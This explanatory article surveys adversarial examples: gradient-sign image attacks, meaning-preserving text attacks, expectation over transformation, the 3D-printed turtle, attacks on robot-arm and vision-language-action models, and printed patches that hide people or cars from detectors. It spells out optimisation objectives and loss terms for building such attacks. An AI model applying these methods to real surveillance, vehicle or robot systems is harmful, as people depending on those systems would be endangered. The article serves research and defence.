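# Adversarial attacks in the physical world and adversarial text that keeps its meaning

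## What an adversarial example is, and why objects and text need different rules

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. In the best-known example, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) adds a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled the altered one a gibbon with high confidence. Spammers were already using adversarial examples in the early 2000s, when they padded their messages with innocent words to get past email filters. Most research since 2014 has concerned images and has mostly kept to one convention, in which the attacker edits a digital file and may change every pixel by a very small amount.

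Neither a printed sign nor a sentence fits that convention. Separating the attacker's goal from what the attacker must leave unchanged helps explain why.

### Goals, constraints and access

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give a definition that separates the attacker's goal from the constraints on the altered input. They wrote it for text, but it works for any kind of input. Let F be the model, x an input that F handles correctly, and x_adv the altered version. The perturbation is the change from x to x_adv. A goal function G(F, x_adv) is true when the model's output is what the attacker wanted. Constraints C₁ to Cₙ are true-or-false conditions on the pair (x, x_adv), such as "the two look alike" or "the two mean the same". The altered input is a successful adversarial example when G and every constraint are true.

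An untargeted attack succeeds if the model labels the panda as anything else. A targeted attack has a stricter goal, because the model must give one particular wrong answer, such as "gibbon".

An adversarial attack needs at least one constraint that keeps the correct answer fixed. Without one, anyone could stop a classifier from answering "panda" by replacing the photograph with one of a bus, and the classifier would have made no mistake. The constraints also affect how to interpret a reported attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model errs *and* the constraints hold. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints on one attack against text classifiers until human raters agreed that the meaning was preserved, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

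Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much, but white-box attacks test a model against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST places a range of "gray-box" attacks between the two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the trained parameters.

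A black-box attacker, who can't inspect the target model, can build an attack on a surrogate model whose internals are visible and then try it on the target. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. Goodfellow and colleagues measured this on images of handwritten digits. Examples built directly against one kind of network made it err 89.4% of the time. Examples built on a second network, which they had trained to resist such attacks, still made the first one err 40.9% of the time. The lower success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

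### How small pixel changes add up

It is not obvious why a change too faint to see should move a model at all. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products:

$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

A positive score s means one class, and a negative score means the other. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Digital images usually store 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest possible step is 1/255. To lower the score, an attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by two steps and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount.

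One such change moves the score by 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.00008. But all 10,000 changes move the score in the same direction, so together they move it by about 0.78. An image that scored 0.5 now scores −0.28 and falls into the other class.

Random noise of the same strength would do almost nothing, because the harm comes from coordinating the changes. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel went up or down, most of the changes would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.008, a hundredth as much. If no pixel moves by more than ε, the average size of a weight is m, and the image has n pixels, the score can move by as much as ε × m × n. This effect grows with n while the limit on each pixel stays the same, so an attacker can move the score further in a larger image without making the changes more visible.

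The same method works on a deep network, even though the network is not a weighted sum. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how wrong the output is, with respect to each pixel. The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel increases the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. This is the fast gradient sign method, which produced the adversarial panda image with ε at 0.007.

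It is less certain that deep networks fail *because* they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests in which networks were less linear along the attack direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind this explanation. Thousands of negligible changes can still add up to a large one, but that probably doesn't fully explain why trained networks are so easy to fool.

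### What the pixel limit stands for

The usual rule for image attacks follows directly from this picture. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage while no pixel moves by more than ε:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

Here L is the loss and y is the correct label. The quantity on the right is the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common choice of ε is 8/255. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) still describes attacks in the classical literature as changes that stay under a small upper limit and succeed when the prediction flips.

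Researchers use the limit as a proxy for guaranteeing that a person sees no difference, and therefore that the correct answer cannot have changed. Goodfellow and colleagues at first had a stricter argument for it. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a model has no good reason to respond to a smaller change. This argument no longer applies at 8/255, and whether people notice a change of that size is an empirical question.

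People often notice these perturbations. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds, some of them perturbed, and asked whether each had been tampered with. People did poorly at the smallest settings, but caught a majority of the altered pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Results differed in other studies. In the user study in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers viewing faces performed at chance at 4/255 and were 60.8% accurate at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at the 8-level setting, although they knew that some images were altered. The studies used different pictures, attacks and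 instructions, so the figures cannot be used to rank them, but they suggest that no single ε marks the limit of what people can see. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) calls its 8/255 change small but does not claim that it is invisible.

An attack on a digital file can still be both close to invisible and completely effective. The undefended bird classifiers that Redgrave and Czajka tested were right about 74% and 77% of the time on clean photographs. Their accuracy fell to zero when the images were altered by 2/255, a change people rarely notice.

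The proxy has a deeper fault that no choice of ε can fix. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a large change by any of the usual measures, yet hardly anyone would notice it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* to argue that such norms track human perception badly. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which several changes to a photograph of a rose hip have the same L-infinity size but only some alter the correct label.

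### Objects, and what an attacker needs

All of the above assumes that the attacker can set pixel values. Someone attacking a camera in the street can only change the object in front of it. The pixels then also depend on the printer's inks, the light, the distance and the angle, so a difference of two brightness levels is unlikely to show up in the image. Physical attacks therefore use stronger patterns, which are usually visible. Attackers often optimise these patterns for their average effect over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

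Does that matter to the attacker? Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, put this question to the whole literature on defences. They sort attackers by how much freedom they have:

- *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives an input and may change it only in ways that nobody can detect.
- *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past an automatic copyright filter, and the viewers will put up with odd cropping so long as they can follow the fight.
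- *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may produce anything that seems genuine to the people present, such as a television advertisement that also triggers a voice assistant.
- *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may produce anything that carries a certain payload. Spam must deliver its advertisement, and malware must still run.
- *Unconstrained input.* Anything goes, as when a thief holds up objects to a stolen phone to get past its face recognition.

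Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would be bound by the first of these, the one closest to the pixel limit, and could not find a compelling one. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, since a subtle attack is easier to deny and may keep working for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can make a bigger one. Their best-known example is the stop sign, which other researchers had proposed altering subtly so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light, and already happens.

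They also showed that the pixel limit gives little protection once an attacker ignores it. When they changed only the background in images of handwritten digits, leaving the digit legible, the best available defence failed every time. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also worked. The line attack needed no knowledge of the model's weights, architecture or training data, only the ability to submit images and see the answers, and it found an error after a median of six queries.

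The argument is strong against defences that claim to make deployed systems secure, but weaker as a case against studying small perturbations at all. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, partly dissents in it. He argues that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and that gradient attacks find such errors. The wider complaint still stands, as *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) reports no systematic framework for deciding when an attack is realistic.

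The useful constraint on a physical attack depends on who is watching and what they would do. It seldom requires the attack to be invisible. A loud pattern on a shirt may pass as fashion in a crowd but draw a guard's attention at a checkpoint.

### Text, where the meaning has to survive

An attacker working with text has to swap, add or delete whole characters or words, because a word can't be altered by 2/255 as a pixel value can. Any reader who compares the two versions will see the difference, unless the attacker uses a trick with character codes, such as a letter from another alphabet that looks identical. Morris and colleagues give the example of a film review that begins "Skip the film", which a classifier correctly marked as negative. When "film" was changed to "films", the classifier marked the review as positive. The change is visible, but this is still an adversarial example because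 the reviewer's advice is the same.

Adversarial text must therefore mean the same as the original rather than look the same, which is much harder to check. A computer can verify a pixel limit exactly, but whether two sentences mean the same thing is a matter of judgement. Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of constraint and illustrate each with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it.

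| Constraint | Version that breaks it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? | The sentence now means something else |
| Grammar | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? | The change introduced an error |
| Overlap | Shall i … thee to a 5umm3r's day? (with "compare" garbled as well) | Too many characters differ from the original |
| Not arousing suspicion | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? | Shakespeare never used "gonna", so a reader may suspect tampering |

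Overlap is the text measure most similar to the pixel limit. A typical version limits the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Like the pixel limit, it is easy to compute but only loosely tied to what readers care about. Replacing "summer" with "winter" is a small edit that ruins the meaning, while a good paraphrase may share few characters with its source.

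Few attacks need all four. Misspelling attacks give up grammar and rely on readers to correct the words, while free paraphrases give up overlap. Here too the right set depends on the attacker's situation, and Morris and colleagues build explicitly on Gilmer's categories. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs clean grammar. People who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered it and don't care, as long as its meaning matches the book's. A sentence that would seem normal in a kindergartner's homework might look odd in an academic paper.

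Keeping the meaning is also different from keeping the label, which is the correct answer to the task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the label from Modern to Early Modern. If the classifier's output changes along with the label, the classifier is correct and the attack has failed.

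A change can also alter a text's meaning without altering its correct label. If a hostile film review says that the critic went on Tuesday, and an attacker changes this to Thursday, the meaning changes slightly but the review is just as hostile. This is a fair test for a researcher checking whether a sentiment classifier is reliable, because only the label has to stay the same. Such a change would not help someone trying to get a particular message past a filter, because the reader needs to receive that message, not just one of the same kind.

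## A 3D-printed turtle classified as a rifle

Early attacks on neural networks gave the model an altered image as a file, so nobody knew whether the image would still fool the model after printing and photographing had distorted it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) showed that some do. A year later, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that such attacks stopped working when the camera moved, and suggested that they posed little danger to self-driving cars. The best-known counterexample is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labeled a rifle from most angles.

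### Printed attacks in front of a camera

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a 2015 classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They printed clean and altered images on office paper and photographed the pages roughly head-on with a phone, in ordinary indoor light. They then used software to crop each picture out of its photograph and gave it to the classifier. They took no steps to make the perturbations survive being printed and photographed.

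They tried three attacks, with 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. One was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. The "basic iterative" attack takes many small steps, and the "least-likely class" attack takes many small steps towards whichever class the model considers least probable. To compare them, Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate. They took the images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, and counted the share that it got right again after the photograph. These are the results when no pixel value could move by more than 16 of 255 levels:

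| Attack | Altered images classified correctly, as files | The same, as photographs | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

For comparison, the classifier was right on 79.8% of the photographed clean images in the fast gradient sign test. The crudest attack kept almost all of its effect, while the one that had been nearly perfect on files lost most of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues think the iterative attacks rely on subtle patterns fitted to exact pixel values, which a camera easily disturbs. In a further test that supports this, they kept only images that, as files, had fooled the model with high confidence, and the destruction rate of the least-likely class attack rose to 87.5%.

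The researchers also fooled a phone app running a different model from the one they used to build the attack. But they avoided extreme angles and lighting, and according to a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the prints seemed to work only directly in front of the camera.

There was already reason to expect adversarial images to fail when the view changed. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (Luo, Boix and colleagues, 2015) worked only with digital images, cropping each adversarial image to the object before classifying it. AlexNet, one of the networks tested, had the right label among its top five guesses for 78.4% of clean images and 0.5% of adversarial ones. Cropping the adversarial images raised their figure to 78.0%.

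Their explanation builds on the weighted sum from the panda example. They found that for images close to a picture of an object the network recognises, the score is roughly a weighted sum, so the object and the perturbation contribute to it separately. Because the network was trained on objects of many sizes in many positions, the object's contribution persists when the picture is cropped. The perturbation's contribution shrinks when its pixels move, because the network had no such training with it.

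Luo and colleagues used the smallest perturbation that would cause an error, so even a slight weakening undid it. This makes the recovery look more dramatic than it was. Perturbations about five to eight times larger still caused errors after the crop.

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested adversarial attacks on YOLO, an object detector, which finds the objects in an image and labels each with a box and a class. They printed 100 photographs of stop signs, along with adversarial versions, and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres the iterative attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres it had almost no effect, with YOLO detecting 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones.

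They then attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove a car towards it with the detector running. In one case, YOLO classified an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and correctly in the others. They argued that a car sees a sign many times as it approaches, so a majority vote over the frames would correct a few errors. Unless someone could make an example that worked in most viewing conditions, they wrote, the subject might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact".

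The evidence was too weak to support that conclusion. YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack had little room to reduce detection further. Distance also didn't always weaken an attack. When Lu and colleagues built a fast gradient sign attack against a traffic-sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO, detection fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The attack probably worked at the longer distance because its pattern was coarser. Their evidence on viewing angle came from one small test. Most importantly, they built every attack for one fixed image, so they could not tell whether an attack built for many views would do better.

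### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such an attack. They started from the ordinary targeted objective. Let x be the original image, x′ the altered one, and P(y_t | x′) the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen class y_t, such as "rifle". The attacker solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p < \epsilon$$

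The double bars stand for some measure of the size of the change, such as the L-infinity norm. The logarithm doesn't change which single image is best, because it increases with the probability.

A camera never delivers x′ itself. It delivers t(x′), where t is a transformation that might rotate the object, move it, dim the light and add noise, and the attacker can't know in advance which t will occur. The attacker can, however, write down a distribution T of plausible transformations and maximise the average result over it:

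$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

This is the objective behind EOT. The constraint has also changed, and now limits the expected *perceived* distance d between the two versions after the transformation, as the classifier receives them. For an object, x is a flat texture file that a renderer wraps around a shape, so the difference between two files is a poor measure of how different the finished objects look.

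Athalye and colleagues did not enforce this limit exactly. They turned it into a penalty with a weight λ:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, \lVert \mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x)) \rVert_2\Big]$$

LAB is a colour encoding in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal visible differences. A larger λ keeps the object closer to its original appearance but weakens the attack.

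The average covers infinitely many views, so the method estimates it by sampling. For the 3D objects, each step took a batch of 40 random views, computed the gradient for each one, and moved the texture along the mean of the 40 gradients. It then clipped any colour value that had left the valid range. Rendering new poses is slow, so a batch could reuse up to 32 views from the previous step.

### A two-view example

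Suppose an attacker can change two spots on an object by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1. The gain is the rise in the target class's score, and the attack succeeds in a view if the gain there is at least 1. The camera has two possible positions:

- in view 1 the gain is 3a − b
- in view 2 the gain is −a + 2b

Spots a and b each help in one view and hurt in the other. An attacker who considers only view 1 sets a to its maximum and b to its minimum. An attacker who uses EOT maximises the average of the two gains, (2a + b)/2, and so sets both spots to their maximum.

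| Change (a, b) | Gain in view 1 | Gain in view 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), the best for view 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1), the best for the average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The change (1, −1) is very strong in view 1 but backfires in view 2, much as the digital attacks did when the camera moved. The change (1, 1) gains half as much in view 1 but succeeds in both views.

A high average gain does not guarantee that the attack works in every view. If we add a view 3 with a gain of −a − b, the average over all three views becomes a/3. This average is highest when a = 1, but the gain in view 3 is then −1 − b, which is never above zero. No choice of a and b fools the classifier in all three views.

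The real method averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so it gives more weight to failures than this example does. A view in which "rifle" has a probability of 0.5 contributes about −0.7 to the average, while one with a probability of 0.001 contributes about −6.9. The optimiser therefore improves the average most by raising the probability of "rifle" in the views where the attack fails badly.

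### Rendering a texture as Mx + b

To run this on a turtle, the attacker needs to know how each pixel of the texture affects the classifier's output, and ordinary 3D software doesn't supply that gradient. Athalye and colleagues found a simple way around the problem. Once the pose, camera and light are fixed, every pixel on the screen is a weighted mix of texture pixels plus a constant. A screen pixel that falls between two texture pixels might take 0.7 of one and 0.3 of the other. The whole picture is then

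$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

Each row of the matrix M contains the mixing weights for one screen pixel, and b, which is unrelated to the b in the two-view example, supplies the background. Renderers already compute which texture point lies behind each screen pixel, so the researchers modified one to output that information and built M from it.

If g is the gradient of the objective with respect to the rendered picture, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀg. The gradient for each texture pixel is the sum of the gradients of the screen pixels in which it appears, weighted by how much it contributes to each. When the camera looks down from above, the pixels on the turtle's belly have zero weight, so that view doesn't change them. M and b change with every pose, so the program recomputes them for each new view.

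For the simulated objects, T contained any rotation, small shifts, plain backgrounds of varying brightness and a narrow range of camera distances. For the printed ones, Athalye and colleagues added errors they expected in the real world. On a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, the light could add or subtract up to 0.15 and multiply the brightness by 0.5 to 2. The red, green and blue channels could each drift separately, by up to 0.15 and by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, because colour 3D printing proved inaccurate and varied from one print to the next. They also added random noise to simulate noise from the camera's sensor.

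Other physical attacks handle these problems with extra penalties, such as for colours a printer can't reproduce (printability) and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels (smoothness). EOT can also be used for sound, where the transformations include the echoes of different rooms.

### What the turtle and the baseball did

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the classifier from the print-and-photograph test, and chose every target class at random. They first altered 1,000 flat ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of shift, rotation, scaling, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of the combinations and the right label in 0.9%. It labeled the unaltered pictures correctly in 70.0% of the same combinations.

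The 3D simulation used ten models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target classes for each, making 200 objects in total. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of an object's random poses. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, so the method usually worked very well but did poorly on some objects.

Then they 3D-printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

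| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised ordinary prints of the same two shapes every time, so neither the shapes nor the printing explains the errors. When the classifier did not choose the target class, it often chose a related one. After "rifle", its most common answers for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and it often labelled the baseball as coffee or a bakery. As an untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts, the turtle succeeded in 98 of 100 photographs.

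The evidence that people would still see a turtle is less formal, because Athalye and colleagues report no test with human viewers. They relied on the LAB penalty and their own judgement that each object remained identifiable, and they concede that some of their perturbations are noticeable. That is probably enough for this claim, since the turtle keeps its shape and an odd pattern on the shell won't make anyone mistake it for a gun. They didn't examine whether a passer-by would find the pattern suspicious.

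### How much the result settled

The turtle showed that an adversarial object can keep fooling a classifier as the angle and light change, a possibility Lu and colleagues had left open. It did less to answer their point about distance. In the simulated views used to design the texture, the farthest camera was only 20% farther away than the nearest, while Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. The classifier also only had to name one object, whereas a car's detector must first find a sign in a street scene.

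In December 2017, some of the Illinois researchers supplied part of the missing evidence. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported physical objects that fooled detectors and found that the attacks needed large perturbations.

EOT relies on T, the attacker's guess about real-world conditions, and doesn't guarantee that an attack will work under conditions outside T. Athalye and colleagues call their model of printing and photography crude, though it was good enough for the two objects they printed.

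A wider T also requires a larger change. In the two-view example, fooling view 1 alone takes changes of only 0.25, and fooling view 2 alone takes about 0.33. Fooling both takes a change of at least 0.8, at a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. If T is too wide, no change will work. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme example of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would erase any change made to the picture.

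An attack designed for a narrow set of conditions, by contrast, can use much fainter changes. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the print-and-photograph test with an attack that computes its loss from the model's outputs on the photographed prints. With the change to each pixel capped at values from 2/255 to 16/255, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The test used only six images, and the main obstacle was distortion from the printer.

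The figures of 82% and 59% come from one turtle and one baseball. A hundred photographs give good evidence about each object but little about how often the attack would work on other objects, and the wide spread in the simulation suggests that the success rate would vary. The attack was also white-box and targeted a single classifier that is now more than ten years old, so the result is out of date as a description of current systems.

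### 3D objects against robots in 2026

Recent tests of the same idea have targeted robots, which can move incorrectly when a network's output is wrong. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network that steers a robot arm using a camera on its wrist. They used EOT to colour an object so that the arm would reach for it instead of its real goal, such as a tomato soup can.

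They also compared a solid object with a flat pattern, using the same optimisation for both. Seen almost straight on, the flat pattern attracted the arm in 73% of simulated runs and the solid object in 78%. At viewing angles of 70 to 90 degrees, the figures were 10.6% and 34.2%, because a flat pattern looks very narrow from the side.

Lee and colleagues also dealt with distance more directly than the turtle's makers had. Their arm started between 25 and 80 centimetres from the object, a range about as wide as the one over which the printed stop signs had failed. Only coarse patterns are visible from far away, while fine detail matters up close, so optimising for both at once requires conflicting changes to the texture. They therefore sampled distant views first and moved gradually to near ones. This raised the average success rate from 73.7%, with all distances mixed, to 80.4%.

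In 30 trials for each combination of object and setting, a real robot arm went to the adversarial object 50% to 73% of the time, compared with 72% to 76% in simulation. Under moving light from an LED screen, the attack's success rate fell to between 33% and 37%. The attacked network was small by current standards.

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked larger and more recent systems called vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to pick up a bowl, and output a robot's movements. They recoloured the object that the robot had to handle, again using EOT, and gave extra weight to critical moments such as the grasp. In simulated tests of four models, the untargeted attack raised the average failure rate of OpenVLA from 24.1% to 88.1%, and that of π0.5, the most robust of the four, from 2.8% to 69.3%. Random noise on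 the same objects raised the π0.5 figure only to 7.4%, so unfamiliar colouring alone does not explain the failures.

With 3D-printed objects and a real arm, tasks failed in about 67% of trials, over 100 trials per task. Flat patches optimised with EOT caused failures in 50% to 57%. The failure rate was again substantially lower than in simulation, where it had stayed above 80% when the camera or the object moved.

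These figures come from white-box attacks. When Chen and colleagues built the texture using OpenVLA and tested it on π0.5, tasks failed 28% to 37% of the time. This rate is far above the model's ordinary failure rate but about half of what a direct attack achieved. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies this kind of transfer as the main obstacle to using physical attacks in practice.

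## Printed patches on people and objects

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, confined to one region, that makes a model err when it is in view. The attacker may use any colours in that region but changes nothing outside it. The turtle's makers, by contrast, recoloured its whole surface and tried to keep it looking like a turtle. Someone who wants to hide a person or a car from a model usually has less surface to work with, but may not mind if everybody can see the pattern.

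Let x be the photograph, p the pattern, and m a mask that equals 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. The altered picture is

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p$$

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The limit ε on each pixel has gone, and a limit on the size of the region has replaced it.

The weighted-sum classifier from the first section shows how small that region can be. Moving all 10,000 of its pixels by 2/255 shifted the score by about 0.78. A patch can turn a mid-grey pixel fully black or white, which changes its value by 0.5 and, at a weight of 0.01, shifts the score by 0.005. Changing about 157 such pixels, or 1.6% of the picture, therefore shifts the score as much as the faint change to all 10,000.

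The patch must leave the object recognisable; a board that hides a person's whole body doesn't count. Even a small patch covers part of its target, so a fair test compares it with a blank or random patch of the same size.

### From eyeglass frames to T-shirts

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues fooled several face-recognition systems with a pattern printed on eyeglass frames. Glasses suit this purpose because they don't look out of place on a face. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the work on frames also introduced the printability and smoothness penalties that later patches adopted. Other researchers later fooled a face-recognition system with stickers on hats.

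In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) to optimise a round sticker over random rotations, sizes and positions. The same print could push a classifier towards a chosen answer, such as "toaster", in almost any picture. The sticker could be next to the object instead of on it.

Hiding from an object detector is harder than fooling a classifier, because a detector proposes many boxes and the attacker has to suppress every one that contains the target. In *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (2019), Thys and colleagues hid people from the YOLOv2 detector by having them hold a patterned piece of cardboard in front of their bodies.

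Two later teams re-tested this design by pasting the pattern onto photographs of pedestrians. They scored the detector by average precision, which combines how many people it finds with how many of its detections are right, and they counted its output on clean photographs as 100%. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) found that the pattern cut the score to 25.0%, against 92.2% for random noise of the same size. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported 5.7% for the same attack, detector and collection of photographs. Differences in how each team trained and pasted the pattern must account for the gap, so comparisons between patches from different papers are unreliable.

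The attack's success also depends heavily on the detector. When Bagley and colleagues tested patches built on YOLOv2 against the newer YOLOv5 family, the Thys design cut a small version's score to 33%, but the largest version still scored 81%. Random noise alone lowered the largest version's score to 88%.

Cloth folds, so a patch printed on clothing distorts in ways that one on flat cardboard does not. To account for this, Xu and colleagues (2020) added a thin-plate spline to the optimisation of their adversarial T-shirt. This transformation bends an image smoothly, as if it were printed on rubber. Later clothing attacks wrap repeating textures around a 3D model of the garment, so that some of the pattern should face the camera from any side.

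### The three terms of a patch objective

Most of these attacks minimise a sum of three terms. Du and colleagues, who wanted to hide cars from a detector looking down on them, write it as

$$L(P) = \max(S) + \delta\cdot \mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P)$$

P is the patch, and S is the set of objectness scores that the detector gives its candidate boxes. An objectness score is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a box is to contain an object. The detector drops boxes that score below a threshold, here 0.5. It still detects the car if even one box remains, so the attacker lowers the highest score.

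The second term is the non-printability score:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(P) = \sum_{u,v} \min_{c\in C} \lVert p_{u,v} - c \rVert_2$$

C is the set of colours that the printer can produce. For each pixel of the patch, the formula measures the distance between the pixel's colour and the nearest colour in C. A patch made only of printable colours scores zero.

The third term is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

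$$\mathrm{TV}(P) = \sum_{u,v} \sqrt{(p_{u,v}-p_{u+1,v})^2 + (p_{u,v}-p_{u,v+1})^2}$$

Suppose a patch is a single row of four grey pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the printer can produce only the greys 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Each pixel has only one next neighbour, so the square root reduces to the absolute difference between the two. The detector scores below are invented, and the weights are δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1.

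| Pattern | Detector score | NPS | TV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes: 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Blocks: 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Plain grey: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

The stripes fool the detector best as a digital file. But the printer turns them into 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, and if the camera is far enough away that each of its pixels covers two of the patch's pixels, it records the averages, 0.5 and 0.5, which are plain grey and hide nothing. The same averaging leaves the blocks at 0.1 and 0.9. The penalties lead the optimiser to choose the blocks, although the blocks do slightly worse as a digital file.

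The weights matter, however. If γ rises to 1, the loss is 1.05 for the blocks and still 0.90 for plain grey, so the optimiser settles on a perfectly smooth, useless patch. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, observed this with strips pasted around cars in aerial photographs. With no smoothness penalty, the strips reduced a car's objectness score by 33% on average. The reduction was about 80% with γ at 1 or 2.5, but fell to 47% at 40, where the pattern had faded to a nearly uniform colour.

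A smoothness penalty helps even in a purely digital test, although it restricts the attacker's choices, probably because software also blends neighbouring pixels when it shrinks a patch to fit a car. Bagley and colleagues found almost no benefit from the same penalty, but they had already built their patches from flat-coloured cells, which survive shrinking without it.

Yan and colleagues extend the first term to lower the average confidence of boxes labelled as people, pull those boxes away from the person's true position, and interfere with the step in which a detector deletes overlapping boxes for the same object. In their digital tests on YOLOv2, this reduced average precision to 0.9%. Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design, still scored 28.4%.

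### Tests from half a metre to sixty metres

In a physical test, Yan and colleagues had volunteers wear a printed patch measuring 24 by 24 centimetres. They placed the camera at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with the wearer facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side, and ran 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They plot the success rates in a chart and describe them in words as strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres, consistently high from the front and "acceptable" from the side.

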